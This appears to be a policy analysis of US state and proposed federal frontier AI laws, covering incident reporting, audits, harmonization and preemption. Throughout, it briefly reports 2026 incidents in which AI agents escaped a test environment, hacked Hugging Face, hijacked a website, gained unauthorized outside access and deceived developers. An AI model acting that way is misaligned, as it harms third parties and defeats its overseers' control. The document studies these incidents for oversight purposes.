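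Companies also have financial reasons to stay silent. Suppose reporting an incident would cost Larkfield $3 million in legal work and lost business, and the state has a one-in-five chance of discovering an unreported incident. With a maximum fine of $1 million, Larkfield's expected penalty for silence is $200,000. Even if discovery were certain, reporting would not be cheaper unless the scandal of having hidden the incident cost more than $2 million on top of the fine. The best argument for keeping incident reports confidential is that it reduces what an honest company loses by filing one. LawAI suggests going further and borrowing from aviation, where people who report an incident can receive protection from sanctions.

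Employees are the obvious people to notice when a company doesn't report, but the law protects only some of them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies. The final text protects staff whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the internal network and sees strange traffic from a test might not qualify.

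Most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 came from victims, journalists and the companies themselves. Reuters linked OpenAI to another event in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, the public learned after OpenAI's disclosure that models from Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Publicity about one company may encourage others to come forward, but no one can tell whether a silent company has had no incidents, missed them or chosen not to disclose them.

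### What officials can do with a report

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page covers the quarterly summaries that large developers must send about the risks of using their models internally. Cal OES coordinates the state's response to earthquakes, wildfires and other emergencies, so it is a reasonable choice of agency for an incident that needs a fast response. But working out why a model deceived its developer requires people who understand how companies train and test models.

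Such people are scarce. Michael Chen, who helped write the report by Ziosi and colleagues, has since joined Cal OES. Another member of the writing group went to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers went to OpenAI, so Cal OES is competing for staff with the companies it oversees.

Even expert staff would have little information to work with. Incident reports can be very short, and LawAI notes that nothing in SB 53 lets Cal OES require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The quarterly summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so a company can limit what the state learns by doing fewer or less thorough assessments. Reason Foundation warns in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that these filings could become a formality unless Cal OES analyzes and shares them. The foundation favors light regulation and LawAI wants stronger reporting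 rules, so their agreement on this point is more persuasive.

The law also limits sharing. Cal OES may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to other developers whose models might have the same flaw. LawAI thinks the law only arguably permits sharing with other states. If Larkfield reported a new way for a model to escape its test environment, Cal OES could not send the report to Larkfield's competitors, even if they were running the same test that week.

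The outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows how much the "verify" half of the approach still depends on permission. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could investigate because OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to study how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. State officials outside California had even less information. When the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues in other states wrote to OpenAI in August, they relied on press reports and Hugging Face's technical account.

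If Cal OES misread a confidential report, hardly anyone could point out the mistake. The company would have no reason to, and nobody else would have seen the report. Legislators could question officials at a hearing, as they did in August, but in that case they already knew about the hack from the news.

### Errors that another law could expose

Some of these mistakes will become apparent because another government chose differently, but others could persist under every law now in force. The table lists the two kinds separately.

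| Assumption | Law that differs | What the difference can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 identifies dangerous models | EU threshold of 10^25, with power to add smaller models | Dangerous models that the states don't cover |
| Revenue identifies the developers that matter | EU duties apply whatever the revenue | Weak practices at a well-funded startup |
| Only very large harms, injuries or certain kinds of deception need reporting | EU Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches | The gap is already visible: OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack in Europe, but California did not require a report |
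| Companies can write their own standards | Illinois audits; outside evaluation under the EU Code | Audits can reveal broken promises, and evaluations can reveal dangerous models |
| Developers will recognize and report incidents | None | Very little, because every regime relies on the developer to come forward |
| Officials can interpret what they receive | None, though New York will have a specialized office | Differences in analysis, if the states may compare files |

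The third row is the best evidence so far that variety helps. One event fell under two regimes, and the contrast made the gap in California's definition easy to see. But OpenAI might have told the AI Office even without a duty to, since the hack had become public. European regulators also still have to decide whether to pass on what they learn. The AI Act allows them to share some of it with their American counterparts, as LawAI notes, but does not require the Americans to act on it.

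The fifth row is more troubling because a company that doesn't notice what its own agents are doing will not report it in Sacramento or Brussels, however regulators define an incident. An Illinois auditor might later find traces in the company's logs, but the audit is not a search for unknown incidents. To find this kind of error, at least one government would need another source of information, such as inspectors who can examine a developer's systems or a rule requiring victims to report attacks by AI agents.

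### The case for disclosure

Defenders of the template have a good reply to much of this, which is that legislators in 2025 didn't know which safeguards worked, and a law requiring a particular test might have locked in the wrong one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. On this view, a disclosure law needs few assumptions, and legislators will learn where they went wrong from the information it produces.

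California has moved quickly. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations followed in November. By December, the attorney general and a state senator had introduced a bill to slow the development of AI and manage its risks better (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). Officials saw how a law had performed and proposed to change it, which is policy learning in the ordinary sense.

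It is less clear how much credit SB 53 deserves. The evidence that persuaded officials came from a victim, OpenAI's voluntary disclosure and researchers OpenAI chose to admit, none of which depended on the law. SB 53's main contribution was a definition precise enough that its failure was public and officials could identify the clause that had not applied. That is useful, but legislators would probably have demanded new rules after the hack anyway. Some of the law's critics also think California could have learned sooner. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have advanced state policy by about two years.

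The defense works much better for safety frameworks than for incident reports. Outsiders can read a framework, compare it with a company's conduct and complain, as the Midas Project did. A disclosure law assumes little about which safeguards work, but it assumes a lot about who will notice trouble and what counts as trouble, and the hack cast doubt on both assumptions. LawAI proposes more disclosure as the remedy, and a supporter of transparency could accept the whole proposal. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as escapes, autonomous cyberattacks and thefts of unreleased weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, not only those above the compute threshold.

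New York and Illinois will begin requiring incident reports on January 1, 2027, under the definition that California's governor now wants to widen, unless they change that definition first. New York's governor signed its law in March and Illinois's signed on July 6, ten days before Hugging Face published its account of the break-in, so neither law could have been written with the break-in in mind.

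## What is gained when frontier laws match?

From January 2027, if Larkfield discovers a critical safety incident, it will be able to send the same report to California, New York and Illinois. It can already plan a single safety framework for all three states, and its staff need only learn one definition of catastrophic risk. Supporters of harmonization (deliberately making laws alike) also expect it to spare companies contradictory orders, produce comparable data, let states share expertise and protect the laws from political attack. Some of these benefits are real, but lower costs, which companies advertise more than any other benefit, are the least important one for businesses as large as Larkfield.

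### The price of a patchwork

The biggest cost estimates come from groups that lobby for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, estimate a potential loss of 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. The Chamber produced this estimate by extending a think tank's projection for one Colorado law to the whole country. That law concerns algorithmic discrimination, such as hiring software that treats some groups unfairly, so it affects many ordinary businesses that use AI, whereas the frontier laws cover a handful of developers. The estimate also assumes that every state has Colorado's rule, so it measures the cost of applying one demanding law everywhere, not what companies lose when laws differ.

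The technology trade group CCIA gives a larger but less well-supported estimate in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). Extra federal tax revenue makes up $561 billion of the total. To calculate it, CCIA took a forecast that AI will raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and attributed the whole gain to preemption. That would be right only if AI added nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would fall to about $56 billion, but CCIA offers no evidence for that or any other share.

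The most relevant compliance estimate for frontier developers comes from a federal rule that never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed quarterly reports to the Commerce Department on the most advanced models. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) cites the official estimate of 5,000 hours a year in total for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. The Chamber, CCIA and another trade group called this far too low, and one technology executive suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart also prompted three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and their estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. He calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable", which seems true of all of these.

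Even the highest figure, $815,500, is only 0.16 percent of $500 million, the revenue above which the heaviest state duties apply. If all fifty states imposed separate duties at that price, the total would be about $41 million, or 8 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.4 percent for one with revenue of $10 billion. Audits and outside evaluations would cost more than the reports in the federal proposal, so these sums are only a rough guide.

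Harmonization also saves only the duplicated work. Suppose Larkfield spends 1,000 hours a year complying with California's law, and each additional state takes 100 hours if its text matches and 600 if it doesn't. For California and two other states, the total is 1,200 hours under matching laws and 2,200 under different ones. At about $100 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a California estimate that Rinehart discusses, matching laws save Larkfield about $100,000 a year.

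In a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) conceded that large companies "can absorb those costs" while early-stage teams often cannot. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) likewise describes the patchwork as manageable for incumbents and ruinous for startups. But the frontier laws already reserve their main duties for large developers. Startups could still pay indirectly, since many build their products on frontier models. According to S&P Global, the startup group Engine expected New York's RAISE Act to cause such difficulties through audit and transparency requirements. The final act requires no audit, and a representative of app makers admitted in the same article that the full economic impact of state laws "remains uncertain".

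The argument that differing laws burden developers is more convincing when it concerns staff time instead of money. Few specialists can test a model for dangerous capabilities, and answering the same question in three formats leaves them less time for testing. Lehane warns that a patchwork of laws would divert resources from safety in this way. How much testing time would be lost depends on who does the extra work, and lawyers would probably do much of it.

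### One model and contradictory rules

A developer can't train a separate frontier model for each state, so contradictory training rules would be a much more serious problem than extra paperwork. In The Regulatory Review's *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze*, Frazier cites Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, who warned that even two training standards would make compliance impossible.

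A single model would struggle to satisfy some pairs of state rules. For example, one state might order developers to remove all virology papers from their training data, while another might require models to answer doctors' questions about viral diseases accurately. But none of the three frontier laws specifies how developers must train a model. And if two rules differ only in strictness, a company can follow the stricter one everywhere. A report that reaches all three states within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit.

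Matching frontier laws have not yet prevented a conflict, because none was imminent. Harmonization would become far more valuable if states began to regulate training. However, states could also avoid conflicting training rules by leaving those rules to the federal government, and their reporting and audit rules could still differ.

### Counting the same incidents

Common definitions do more for policy learning than they do for company budgets. Suppose that in one year, frontier models escape their developers' control 42 times and injure someone in two of those cases. Thieves also copy model weights six times, without hurting anyone. Three imaginary states define an incident differently:

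| State | What counts as an incident | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A | Escapes that cause injury | 2 |
| B | Escapes that cause injury, and all thefts of weights | 8 |
| C | All escapes, but no thefts | 42 |

The counts add up to 52 for only 48 events because all three states count the two escapes that caused injury. Someone who saw only the totals might also conclude that companies behave worst in State C, even though the same companies and models operate in all three states. A Cato Institute witness raised a similar concern in Massachusetts, testifying that any transparency rules there were "almost certain to measure and report inconsistently with competing states".

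If all three states used State B's definition, each should count eight incidents. Officials still couldn't add the figures, since they would cover the same eight events, but they could check them against one another. If State A recorded seven, officials would learn that either a company had failed to report there or the offices had interpreted the definition differently. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, finds that the two laws define a critical safety incident identically. Officials should therefore be able to make this check for incidents in 2027, if they are allowed to compare files.

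But states can also share a bad definition, in which case California, New York and Illinois could all miss another hack like the one on Hugging Face.

A state can improve its definition of an incident and still compare its incidents with those of other states. If a broader definition includes everything in the narrower one, and each report gives the reason the event qualifies, officials can pick out the events that meet both. State B could find the two injuries among its eight incidents and compare them with State A's two. To compare incidents, states need a common core that they all count, and each can add others.

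### Shared expertise and shared opponents

Matching laws could help states with few specialists. New York charges large developers for the cost of its AI office, so that office may have more money for analysis than similar offices in other states. If it published guidance on what counts as dangerous deception by a model, a state with the same definition could use the guidance immediately. Similarly, if a California judge decided when a safety framework is misleading, an Illinois judge could consult that ruling because the two laws use nearly the same words, but would not have to follow it.

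Permission to share files matters at least as much as shared wording. Gluck notes that New York's regulator may send incident reports to other government bodies at its discretion, whereas California's law, as LawAI reads it, only arguably allows sharing with other states. To investigate a company together, two states must be able to share files, but their laws can differ somewhat.

The political benefit is harder to establish. Opponents of state AI laws often complain about conflicting rules, so matching laws would plausibly be easier to defend. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and that a later attempt to attach preemption to a defense bill also failed. Neither episode tested whether matching laws are easier to defend, because no state had enacted a frontier law when Congress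 rejected the moratorium, and only California had one when the second attempt failed.

Matching text also doesn't satisfy people who oppose any state regulation of AI. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accuse four large states of trying to impose their will on the rest of the country. This complaint becomes stronger if those states act together. Matching laws are also easier to defeat together in court, because a ruling against a clause in SB 53 would threaten the same clause in New York and Illinois.

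### Massachusetts goes further

On July 24, 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed a $575.4 million economic development package that included AI rules, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The frontier AI chapter was a small part of the bill, which had 365 separate policy sections according to the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *MTF Summary of the Senate Mass Wins Act* (2026).

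Most of the chapter follows the template, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, California's 15-day reporting deadline, New York's wording on how a developer "handles" each risk, and a yearly audit like Illinois's. But the new bill requires outside evaluation, which CSIS noted was optional in an earlier Massachusetts bill. Senator Rush's amendment, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), proposed the outside evaluation, yearly audits and regular risk reports on July 23, the day before the bill passed.

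News reports describe the interval between evaluations differently. PYMNTS gives it as four months, while Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, gives it as 120 days. The text that the Senate passed, Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3228*, sets several intervals, which are easy to confuse:

| Duty | Who does the work | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the catastrophic risks of the company's models | The developer | At least every 180 days |
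| Independent evaluation of the models and the risk report | An outside evaluator | At least every 120 days; the developer must also engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report |
| Audit of compliance with the developer's framework and disclosure duties | An outside auditor | Every year |

The correct figure is therefore 120 days, and "four months" is a fair approximation. Larkfield would need at least three evaluations a year.

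The evaluators would have access to Larkfield's most capable models and to unredacted documents, and could question the company. They would have to state whether they disagreed with the company's assessment of any risk, then publish their report, with limited redactions, within 30 days of delivering it. A Massachusetts evaluator could therefore tell the public that a model was dangerous, whereas an Illinois auditor checks only compliance. But Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development.

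The Massachusetts Senate bill also defines a critical safety incident more widely than California does. The theft or accidental release of model weights would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would a loss of control that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Massachusetts officials would therefore receive reports that California's might not. The two states could still compare cases involving injuries, because the bill's definition includes the injuries that California counts.

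The timing is a weakness. Rush's amendment set the start of evaluations at January 1, 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. It gave the attorney general a year to produce a plan that includes standards for evaluators. Companies might therefore have to hire evaluators before the state had decided who was qualified. Companies would also normally pay their evaluators, which gives an evaluator a reason to please the client, even though the bill forbids tying the fee to the result.

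The bill may never become law. The House version, which passed 148–2 on July 8, has no frontier AI provisions (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Six legislators have been negotiating a common text since July 30, and new rules allow votes on bills under negotiation after July (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). On December 3 they still had no agreement. The House's lead negotiator said lawmakers might not finish all 12 of the bills then under negotiation, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic. The session ends on January 5, 2027, and unfinished bills do not carry over. Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her own proposal, would also have to agree.

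### Confusing or just strict?

OpenAI and Google oppose the Massachusetts provisions, while Anthropic and the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project support them. In August, OpenAI wrote to lawmakers asking them to consider an annual audit like Illinois's. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

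It isn't clear what would confuse anyone. No other state has an evaluation duty that contradicts the Massachusetts one, and a company could follow both the Illinois law and the Massachusetts bill. If every state copied the Massachusetts bill, the inconsistency would disappear, but OpenAI would still face at least three evaluations a year. OpenAI seems to object mainly to how strict the rule is. That can be a good reason to oppose a law, but it isn't the reason Fowler gave.

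The car comparison is also weaker than it first appears. A brief inspection makes sense for cars because engineers know a great deal about what makes them dangerous, but evaluations of frontier models are in large part meant to find out what makes the models dangerous.

OpenAI also argues that evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from attacks. But the Senate's text doesn't require an evaluation before each release, so Larkfield could release a model in March and have evaluators examine it in May. Evaluations might still cause delays if they occupied the staff who prepare releases, or if the company waited for a good result before releasing.

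Lehane argues more convincingly that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems. Someone testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon might need information that a private evaluator can't see. This argument would be decisive if federal testing were compulsory and states received the results. But CSIS describes federal testing before release as voluntary, and the Massachusetts bill wouldn't prevent federal experts from doing their own tests. OpenAI has also accepted the principle of outside evaluation elsewhere, by signing the European Code of Practice, which generally calls for it.

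Anthropic's case for the bill also has a gap. Its head of North American government affairs, Brian Peters, said AI companies "should not be grading their own homework", according to *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026), an account of an event that Anthropic sponsored. Peters added that the government needs the power to act on an evaluator's findings. The bill would allow fines for missing reports, false statements or broken promises, but it wouldn't let the state block the release of a model that an evaluator considered dangerous.

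### OpenAI's strategy and Anthropic's

Lehane calls OpenAI's plan to build a national standard out of matching state laws "reverse federalism". In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, he says the plan follows the technology industry's campaign on data privacy, in which lobbyists secured near-identical state laws while Congress failed to pass a federal one. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they didn't let people sue over violations.

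OpenAI has a commercial interest in this approach, because it can plan around and afford laws that require disclosure, carry modest fines and create little new liability. Encode's Nathan Calvin accuses the company of weakening the laws in California and New York. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one group had engineered the governor's decisions. But Calvin was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audits. The common standard OpenAI supports can evidently become stricter, at least when the company finds the new duty acceptable.

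Anthropic has supported successively stricter laws. Its 2025 proposal for legislators was among the lightest of the nine sets of rules that CSIS compared. In 2026 it endorsed the Illinois audits, which several technology trade groups opposed, according to *Show Your Work* by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. It then endorsed the Massachusetts evaluations. Rozen's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that in June the company urged Congress to require independent safety tests and not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one.

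Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it stands to gain from strict rules if customers and investors value its reputation for safety. A public evaluation could confirm that reputation or expose a rival's weaknesses. Strict rules would also cost smaller competitors a larger share of their revenue. If an evaluation cost $2 million, three a year would cost 1.2 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, but 0.06 percent for one with $10 billion. Anthropic could also lose from the rule if an evaluator found that its own models were dangerous.

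Legislators would learn different things from the two strategies. If states followed OpenAI's, officials could compare several years of reports under the same duties, but they would learn little about evaluations that no state required. Anthropic's would test new duties in practice, but the duties would accumulate quickly, and their effects would be hard to separate if Massachusetts began evaluations before Illinois received its first audit in 2028. If each state only adds to the last state's law, legislators also won't find out whether an older duty has become unnecessary.

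### One rule for the whole country

The US Chamber, CCIA, Frazier and Thierer would prefer Congress to override state laws with a single national standard. Their best argument concerns experiments that states can't run. Frazier proposes a regulatory sandbox, in which companies could release products under fewer rules in return for closer oversight and required information sharing. His plan would shield these companies from stricter state laws that might otherwise prevent the trial. He also suggests a temporary moratorium on certain state laws so that companies could use the sandboxes that a few states already have.

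A sandbox could test whether a lighter rule is good enough if regulators decided in advance what to measure and published the results. A moratorium would allow such a test but wouldn't require anyone to run one. A failed test could also harm people anywhere in the country.

Opponents of state regulation are not the only ones who prefer a national rule. OpenAI and Anthropic both want a federal law, as does Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the Massachusetts provisions and is one of the six negotiators. At the event Moberg covered, Finegold said that states should not be pursuing AI legislation but would continue until a federal law was in place.

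## Can laws match and still produce learning?

States could still experiment under a federal law, and their laws could produce evidence without differing in every clause. Legislators and scholars have proposed several designs in which governments share most of a rule but leave part of it open to correction. Each design helps governments learn only to the extent that it meets four conditions: the rules vary between places or over time, people can see the results, someone compares them, and someone can change the rule in response. The table rates each design separately, though a law could combine several.

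| Design | Do the rules vary? | Can people see the results? | Does someone compare them? | Who can change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same definitions, different duties | Yes | More easily, because states count the same events | Nobody has the job | Each legislature |
| Federal ceiling (states may not add rules) | Only over time | One federal agency can | One federal agency | Mainly Congress |
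| Federal floor (states may add stricter rules) | Only toward stricter rules | Federal and state officials, in part | Depends on the law | Congress and the states |
| State accepts a federal rule in place of its own | Less, once companies use the option | The state may see less | Nobody has the job | State officials, but only to accept a federal rule |
| Required reviews | Over time | Officials can | The reviewing office | New York's office; California's can only recommend |
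| Competing private verifiers | Between verifiers | Yes, with redactions | Only if a regulator orders a second opinion | The licensing agency |
| Law that expires unless renewed | Over time | No better than before | Only if the law requires an evaluation | The legislature, which has to decide |
| Approved departures from a common rule | Yes | The reviewing body can | The reviewing body | The reviewing body |
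| Shared goals, local methods | Yes | Participants must report | Their peers | Participants, at regular intervals |

### Same definitions, different duties

California, New York and Illinois have more or less ended up with the first design, because Illinois adds an audit to definitions that all three share. If Illinois had also chosen its own compute threshold, its audits and the other states' disclosures might cover different models, and officials could not check one against the other.

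But if laws share a flawed definition, every comparison between them leaves out the same cases, and two federal drafts from 2026 show how much a few words can change what a definition covers. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft used the states' definition of a frontier model but did not require the deaths or damage that make a risk catastrophic to come from a single incident.

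Suppose a model acting without human supervision is likely to carry out 200 separate cyberattacks, each causing $10 million in damage. The total is $2 billion, but no single attack comes near the states' threshold of $1 billion. Only the June draft would have treated this as a catastrophic risk. In July the sponsors replaced that draft with the FRONTIER Act, which restored the single-incident condition, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The condition may be sensible because it keeps ordinary crime out of a law about catastrophes, but no state has tried the broader wording, so nobody knows what the narrower wording misses.

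### A federal floor or a ceiling

The June draft, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could have kept general laws and laws about what happens after a developer makes a model available. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the three frontier laws to be among those most affected, but noted that the line between development and use is hard to draw. Illinois probably could not have told Larkfield how to test a model before release, but it might still have been able to require a report when customers used the released model in an attack.

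In return, the draft would have written much of the template into federal law and gone further than Illinois on audits. Every six months, licensed private organizations would have checked whether a company's safety framework was adequate, as well as whether the company had followed it. Bullock (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026) called this the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that the preemption made the bill harmful on balance. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

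A ceiling would help learning because one agency would receive every report in the same format and could compare companies without asking three states for their files. In Callander and Harstad's model, a central government can sometimes help by imposing one rule after states have run their trials. But this ceiling would have come before those trials, and the Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, might never have taken place.

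The July version of the FRONTIER Act also set a ceiling on state law by barring new state duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Its summary listed the three state laws as targets and mentioned no end date. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised it for offering uniform standards instead of a fifty-state patchwork. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

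By December the leading proposals had changed direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department without overriding stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Have private organizations assess developers, with no binding federal safety standards | Trahan's bill; Obernolte has not formally joined it |
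| MONITOR Act | Require federal approval before the release of an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff announced it on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Place government evaluators inside AI companies and set safety standards for models | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

None of these is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them after the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

Under a federal floor, Massachusetts could still require the outside evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic have argued about. If federal law required two assessments a year and Massachusetts required three, officials could count the flaws found only in the third. But states could not test requirements lighter than the federal minimum. Their room to experiment would also depend on how strict the floor is. The revised FRONTIER Act would leave states free to try almost any safety standard, whereas MONITOR's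 licensing could leave them with little to add. A floor seems safest for duties that governments already agree on, and CSIS sees a consensus emerging around published safety frameworks.

Every frontier law now in force relies on developers to notice and report their own incidents. The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside companies, where they could see what a company had missed or kept quiet. This would help officials learn even if every state had the same rules. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

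The executive branch may also change the evidence before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If they do, the first Illinois audits will no longer show what happens when a company has its first outside audit.

### Letting a federal rule stand in

States have already prepared for a federal law through their equivalence clauses, which Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains. A state agency designates a federal standard that is substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. A developer can then file a declaration and follow the federal standard instead of the state's. If the developer violates the federal standard, it also violates state law. California and New York allow this substitution only for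 incident reports, but Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits.

An equivalence clause can let a state adopt an improvement without a new vote. According to its summary, the July FRONTIER Act would count a loss of control as a critical safety incident, without California's condition that someone die or be injured. If Congress passed that definition and California designated it, companies that chose the federal standard would have to report escapes like the one that led to the Hugging Face hack. But a company that wanted to report less could stay with the narrower state rule.

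Deciding whether two rules are equivalent can also be difficult. The June draft's definition of an incident was broader than the states' because it did not require actual harm, but narrower because it left out models that deceive their developers. Its 15-day deadline matched California's but was five times as long as New York's. California officials might reasonably have accepted the draft's rules as equivalent while New York officials rejected them, although both states' laws use much the same test.

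The greatest risk is that a state can no longer see the results. SB 53 lets officials designate a federal standard, even one that requires no report to California. Larkfield could then report only to the federal government, and California would have fewer incidents to summarize each year. Both of Trahan's 2026 texts would help by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports. But in California, Cal OES analyzes the incidents, so the attorney general would have to pass the reports on.

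Illinois has the most to lose as a source of evidence. If its officials accepted a federal audit and all six developers in the earlier example switched to it, the state's own audit would end without a repeal vote. If only three switched, researchers could compare two kinds of audit, but the companies would have chosen the kind that suited them. A difference in findings could then reflect which companies switched rather than which audit was better. Illinois could reduce the problem by accepting a federal audit only if it received the full report.

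Morrison Foerster also sees a legal benefit in clauses that accept equivalent federal rules. Courts sometimes conclude that Congress meant to override state law even though it did not say so, and these clauses give them less reason to reach that conclusion. The clauses would not protect a state law if Congress explicitly barred states from setting stricter rules.

### Reviews on a timetable

A single state can learn by changing a rule and comparing the results before and after. California and New York both provide for this, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, while New York's AI office can write new reporting duties.

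Suppose only a quarter of the incident reports New York receives in 2027 explain what caused the incident. The office could require an explanation starting in July 2028, then see whether the share rises and whether the explanations help it spot repeated failures. Companies would probably send the same explanations to California. That would make California a poor comparison, but it would get better reports without changing its law.

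New York's arrangement meets the last condition better than California's because an office with rulemaking power can act on what it finds. But the same officials write the rule, collect the evidence and judge whether the rule worked, and after a year of defending a new form they have some reason to find it useful. California avoids part of this problem by separating the two jobs, but a recommendation can be ignored, as the sponsors of the Uniform Commercial Code found when no state adopted their new law on sales.

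The federal bills borrowed from both states. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft required yearly recommendations on definitions from 2028 and gave the Commerce Secretary power to make rules. The July bill went further and let a federal official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but not lower them. If tests showed that a smaller model was dangerous, the official could not have lowered the compute threshold to cover it. Raising thresholds makes sense if the main worry is that ordinary models will come to exceed them. The evidence from 2026 suggests that the thresholds are at least as likely to miss a dangerous model, so a useful review has to be able to lower them as well as raise them.

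### Competing verifiers

Another approach keeps the law the same everywhere but lets compliance checkers use different methods. The government licenses several independent verification organizations, and each developer hires one. One organization might attack a model to see what it reveals, while another might interview engineers and examine how the company protects its model weights.

California began to build such a system on September 9, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. Virginia's legislature considered a licensing system too, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law it enacted, SB 384, only orders a study. That may be good for learning, because Virginia can read California's criteria, and perhaps the first Illinois audits, before it commits to a system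 of its own.

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, contains a much more detailed version. It covers developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. At least every six months, a verification organization would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the findings first. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy. State attorneys general who opted in could challenge excessive redactions.

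Andrew Freedman leads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for such organizations. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argued that freezing perfect rules in place won't work and that governments need "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The July bill fits only half of that description, because a licensed organization would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless someone proved willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Few organizations would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but the immunity leaves loss of the license as the main penalty for careless work. The June draft, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office summarized it, would have allowed the government to revoke a license for obsolete methods, among other failures.

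Competition could also reward lax verification, because a developer that chooses its own verifier may prefer the one that finds the fewest problems. Very few companies meet the July bill's spending threshold, so a verifier that lost one client could lose a large part of its income. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on the market and the verifiers' independence, which might reveal such pressure.

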